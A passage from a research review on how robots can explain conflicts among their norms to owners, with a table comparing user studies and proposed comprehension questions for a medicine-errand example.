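An owner can check each step without thinking about every possible plan, the task Siu's participants found so difficult. The steps also include the queue and the walk, so they address the kind of factual question some of Eifler's participants wanted to ask. The disadvantage is length, because one conflict among three norms takes four sentences, and the errand has a second conflict that needs its own steps.

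The smallest conflict doesn't always have the simplest argument. Showing that three norms clash might take a long chain of deductions, even when a clash among five others is obvious. None of the experiments described here compared a list of norms with a step-by-step argument, or a smallest conflict with a larger one, so they don't show which kind of explanation an owner would follow more easily.

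### Comprehension, preference and success

The studies differ in what they measured and in whether the participants faced a conflict between norms.

| Study | Main measure | Conflict between norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenman and colleagues | Correct translations | No |
| Siu and colleagues | Correct judgments about plans | No, but "no plan exists" was a possible answer |
| Hurley and colleagues | Correct judgments about plans | No |
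| Eifler | Points scored, plus ratings | No, between goals |
| *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* | Points scored, plus ratings | No, between goals |
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Ratings of understanding and trust | Yes, but no minimal conflict shown |
| *LEGOS-SLEEC* | Time to resolve a conflict | Yes, for people repairing rules |

The studies that tested understanding used formulas or specifications, not explanations of conflicts. Those that presented conflicts measured points, time or opinions. These measures can give different results, as when chat users gave higher ratings but scored no better. People can also do well without much understanding, through trial and error or, as may have happened in the SLEEC-LLM test, by copying suggested repairs.

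A more direct test would show people a conflict and ask what follows from it. The theory of minimal conflicts supplies the correct answers. For the medicine errand, an experimenter could ask:

- Would consent to the card charge be enough for the robot to obey all the other norms?
- Would a later deadline be enough?
- Would both together be enough?
- Would it help to let the robot use its camera?

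The correct answers are no, no, yes and no. Someone who sees both conflicts has enough information to answer all four questions, but someone who sees only {N1, N2, N3} could easily get the first wrong. If people who saw both conflicts still gave wrong answers, the problem would lie in how the robot presented the conflicts. Experimenters could also use the same questions to compare a list of norms with a list that also includes facts, or with a step-by-step argument.

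A test of these explanations should include people who did not write the norms and who would be harmed if the robot broke one. Eifler's participants could give up a goal and lose only a few points, but an owner may refuse to accept theft under any circumstances. That owner might understand the conflict and still reject every repair the robot offers, so an experiment would need to measure agreement separately from understanding.
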